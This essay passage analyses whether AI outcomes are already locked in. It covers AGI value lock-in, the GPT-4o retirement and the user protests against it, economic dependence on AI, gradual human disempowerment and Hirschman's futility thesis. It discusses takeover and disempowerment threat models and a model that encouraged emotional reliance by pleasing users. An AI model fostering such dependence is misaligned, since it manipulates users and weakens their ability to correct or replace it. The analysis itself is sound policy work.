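A reader replied that a point of no return exists only relative to a set of possible actions. For a falling ball, it depends on the strength of the net available to catch it. Kokotajlo agreed and said he had meant the point of no return for a particular group of people with a particular amount of influence.

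A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the cost of reversing some development grows by 20% a year while a group's means shrink by 10% a year (both figures are invented). If the group now has m times the means it needs, then

years left = ln m ÷ ln(1.2 ÷ 0.9)

A group with five times the means it needs now has about 5.6 years, and one with ten times has eight. For a group with only half of what it needs, it is already too late. All three face the same chips and models. It might therefore be too late for a few safety researchers but not for the American and Chinese governments acting together. Recommending Plan A makes sense only if those governments have not passed their own point of no return.

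### Values that could last for millions of years

The most extreme lock-in claim is about what could happen after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do all the mental work that people do. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of values perfectly and to run institutions that pursue them for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. Human institutions drift from their original goals because their members die, disagree and reinterpret what the founders wanted. A digital system could keep exact copies of its goals and check them against each other for errors.

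In an interview quoted in *What is lock-in?*, Finnveden defines a property of the world as locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. This definition covers anything stable, including things nobody wants to change, such as the survival of a famous mathematical proof, so something can be locked in without making anyone worse off. Defining lock-in as a state that is very hard or impossible to leave excludes at least some of these cases.

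Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's argument about lock-in does not show that existing models and compute already fix future AI risk. They begin by calling the long-term future "currently unpredictable and undetermined". They fear an institution that can defend itself, watch for rebels and repair its own equipment without human help, and no existing model can do all of that for a state. Model weights may last as long as anyone keeps copying them, but they don't stop people from building something different. Someone who accepts the argument has a strong reason to care about what developers build next, because that could settle matters that existing systems leave open.

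### Four questions for any claim of lock-in

Four questions help to separate a fixed outcome from one that is only expensive to change:

- What would it cost to reverse the state?
- Who could do it?
- How long would the state last if nobody maintained it?
- Does it fix the outcome, or only make some options more expensive?

To support the strongest claim that AI is already locked in, a situation should be impossible or ruinous to reverse, last without upkeep, and lead to the same outcome whatever people do. The table applies the questions to three cases.

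| | Open weights in circulation | Users' attachment to GPT-4o | An economy that leans on AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of reversal | No sum would be enough | Protests and lost subscriptions | Perhaps 1% of world output at first, plus falling share prices |
| Who could do it | Nobody | OpenAI | Governments, or investors |
| Duration without upkeep | Indefinite | Until OpenAI stopped running the model | Until companies stopped spending |
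| Effect on the outcome | Keeps one model's abilities available | Delayed the retirement | Makes a halt more expensive |

Open weights come closest to true lock-in, since nobody can find and delete every copy. How much people can still reverse depends on their aim. They can no longer make the model unavailable, but they can still reduce the harm people do with it by repairing the software it can attack, screening orders for dangerous biological materials, or limiting who has enough chips to run thousands of copies.

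### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 it introduced GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands of people protested online within hours, many under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers within days.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed a personal attachment to the model, and 13% described work that depended on it. The forced loss of choice also helped turn individual complaints into a shared demand for users' rights. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are better evidence of how strongly some people felt than of how many felt that way.

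*The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) examined 150 posts from the first 48 hours and found that 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones expressed attachment. Naito concluded that attachment quickly shortens the time companies and regulators have to change or withdraw a model. This is close to Collingridge's dilemma, except that affection, rather than money, makes change difficult.

Later events suggest that the period narrowed but did not close. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That percentage understates demand, since people on the free plan could not choose it. More than 20,000 people signed a petition against the decision and some threatened to cancel their subscriptions, according to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*.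 OpenAI retired the model anyway, so the first protest had extended its time in ChatGPT by 190 days.

Software developers could still use GPT-4o in their own products, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that OpenAI will end this access on 14 January 2027. OpenAI gave three months' notice, although its policy promises at least six. Even customers whose businesses depended on the model could not hold the company to that policy.

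OpenAI could also control the model while people were still using it. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that in September 2025 the company confirmed that ChatGPT might switch to another model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. In the 61,846 posts Wu collected, users objected to changes like this as well as to the retirement itself.

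This was a fairly easy test, however, because OpenAI wanted to retire the model, had newer ones to offer and lost few customers when it did. A company would find it much harder to withdraw its most profitable model, and a hospital that had rebuilt its procedures around a model would have more to lose than a person who missed a chatbot's style. But Anthropic suspended Fable 5 as soon as the government's order arrived, even though many customers relied on it.

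The protest may have had a more lasting effect on later models. OpenAI says users' complaints directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which it gave more personality and controls for warmth. It had earlier said that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o partly by reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance". If users most wanted back the traits that made them dependent, a company could retire a model and still pass on some of its risk to later ones. One critic cited in VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* thought the campaign was itself evidence of the problem, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement.

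Some supporters now want OpenAI to release GPT-4o's weights, which would change the answers in the table. In October 2026 one of them proposed publishing the weights as an archive, without the training data or methods, according to 凤凰网's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). OpenAI would no longer have to pay to run the model, but neither the company nor any government could ever withdraw it again. Users' attachment did not lock in GPT-4o, but it could persuade a company to lock in a model by releasing its weights.

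### An economy that leans on AI

Economic dependence on AI can make it harder to withdraw existing models and harder to stop further growth, but the resistance comes from different groups. Companies and workers who use AI every day will resist losing the models they have. Investors, builders and chip suppliers will resist an end to construction. A freeze on new chips and training would mainly hurt this second group, because daily users would keep the tools they already rely on. The fact that millions of people use AI at work is therefore weak evidence that governments could never stop further growth.

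AI companies' capital spending is almost 1% of world output. If it stopped all at once and the money went nowhere else, output would fall by about that much, and further as suppliers laid off staff and shareholders, feeling poorer, spent less. World output fell by about 3% in 2020, partly because governments closed much of the economy to slow a pandemic. A halt to AI investment would be painful, but governments have accepted larger losses when they believed the danger was real and immediate.

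If AI spending kept growing at 70% a year, as it recently has at the large cloud companies, it would approach 3% of world output in two years. Limits on finance make that unlikely, but even slower growth would make a halt to AI development more expensive the later it came.

This dependence lasts only while companies raise and spend the money again every year, so it could end without a government decision. Between March 2000 and October 2002, the Nasdaq share index, which was full of internet companies, lost almost 80% of its value. Telephone companies laid fewer cables and several went bankrupt, but the existing cables stayed in the ground and other companies bought them cheaply. A crash in AI shares would similarly cut the flow of new chips without removing those already installed, and it might let buyers who could not afford the installed chips before acquire some of them.

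The political effects are harder to predict. Companies with large profits can spend them on lobbying, as Nvidia did successfully against American export controls on its chips, and people whose pensions depend on AI shares may vote to protect them. But data centres also provoke opposition. Texas has just elected a governor who promised to halt new ones, though voters had many other issues to consider.

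### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case for lock-in through dependence. States have needed people as taxpayers and soldiers, and companies have needed them as workers and customers, which has given ordinary people some influence over both. If AI takes over more of these roles, institutions will need people less and have less reason to serve them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could end in an existential catastrophe even if no AI system seizes power and no single advance transforms the technology.

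This account gives a reason to believe that later decisions might fail. Each step is easy to reverse on its own. A company that replaced its accountants with AI can hire accountants again, but it would have higher costs than competitors that kept using AI, so reversal requires a law that binds all of them. By then the government may depend on taxes from AI companies and advice from AI systems. Competition keeps the arrangement going without anyone maintaining it, and the people who might want to undo it have less influence each year.

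One objection is that political power does not come only from being useful. Retired people produce little, yet they vote, and in many democracies governments are afraid to cut their pensions. The usual reply is that in countries that get most of their income from oil, governments need little tax from their citizens, and many of these governments are authoritarian. Norway remained a democracy after becoming rich from oil, but it already had strong democratic institutions when it found the oil. Both sides could therefore agree that a country's initial institutions matter a great deal.

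*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the account by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by Kasirzadeh. It points out that such scenarios combine a gradual loss of human influence with uninterrupted progress in AI. That is a large assumption, since a society with failing institutions might struggle to pay for ever larger data centres or protect them from angry citizens.

The same assumption limits what the argument implies about existing systems. In a full freeze, companies could keep adopting today's models wherever they were worthwhile. Suppose that this eventually covered 30% of paid work (an invented figure). People would still do the other 70% and pay taxes, and they could still strike or refuse to serve. People would lose nearly all their influence only if AI did nearly everything institutions now need people for, which almost certainly requires models nobody has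 trained yet. Kulveit and colleagues think people can avert this outcome, though only with a great deal of research, international coordination and regulation.

### The futility thesis and the opposite mistake

Arguments that nothing can be done have a long history outside AI. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman described three arguments that opponents of reform had used repeatedly for two centuries: that a reform will make the problem worse (perversity), that it will endanger some earlier achievement (jeopardy), and that it will change nothing because deeper forces determine the result (futility). Vilfredo Pareto and Gaetano Mosca, for example, made the futility argument when European countries extended the vote to ordinary people, claiming that a small elite would go on ruling no matter who voted.

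Hirschman noticed that people often combine futility and perversity arguments, although the two are hard to reconcile. Critics of American export controls sometimes argue both that smuggling makes the controls useless and that the controls have driven China to build its own chip industry. If the controls had no effect on China's supply of chips, they would give it little reason to build that industry. Both criticisms could be partly right if the controls have a small effect now and a harmful one later, but then the critic has to estimate the size of each effect.

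The futility thesis can be right even though it is old and convenient. Some reforms do fail completely, and sometimes a rival will release the same model anyway. But when the thesis concerns future decisions, believing it helps to make it true. If officials in ten countries each decide that a treaty is hopeless, there will be no treaty, and the result will seem to confirm their view. A claim of futility should therefore come with a reason that would still hold if people stopped believing the claim. The claim that published weights can't be recalled passes this test, because nobody can recall them however determined they are, but many predictions about what governments will never do fail it.

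Hirschman also found that reformers exaggerate too, for example by claiming that disaster will follow unless people act immediately. People who make this claim about AI often treat every irreversible step as decisive. Publishing a model is usually irreversible, but most models on Hugging Face have hardly any downloads and make no difference to the risk of catastrophe.

Permanence is only half of what matters. Suppose that publishing a model adds 0.01 percentage points to the annual risk of catastrophe, permanently. Over 20 years that comes to about 0.2 points. A reckless two-year race between companies, which they could call off on any day, might add 2 points a year, or about 4 in total. The race would do 20 times as much damage although every step of it was reversible. (All these figures are invented.)

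People who treat one step as decisive are also likely to give up once someone has taken it. GLM-5.3 can turn Firefox's security fixes into attacks, and nobody can now withdraw it. But the time users wait for those fixes can still change. If Firefox's developers deliver them in hours instead of days, attackers with the same model have much less time to attack users who haven't updated.
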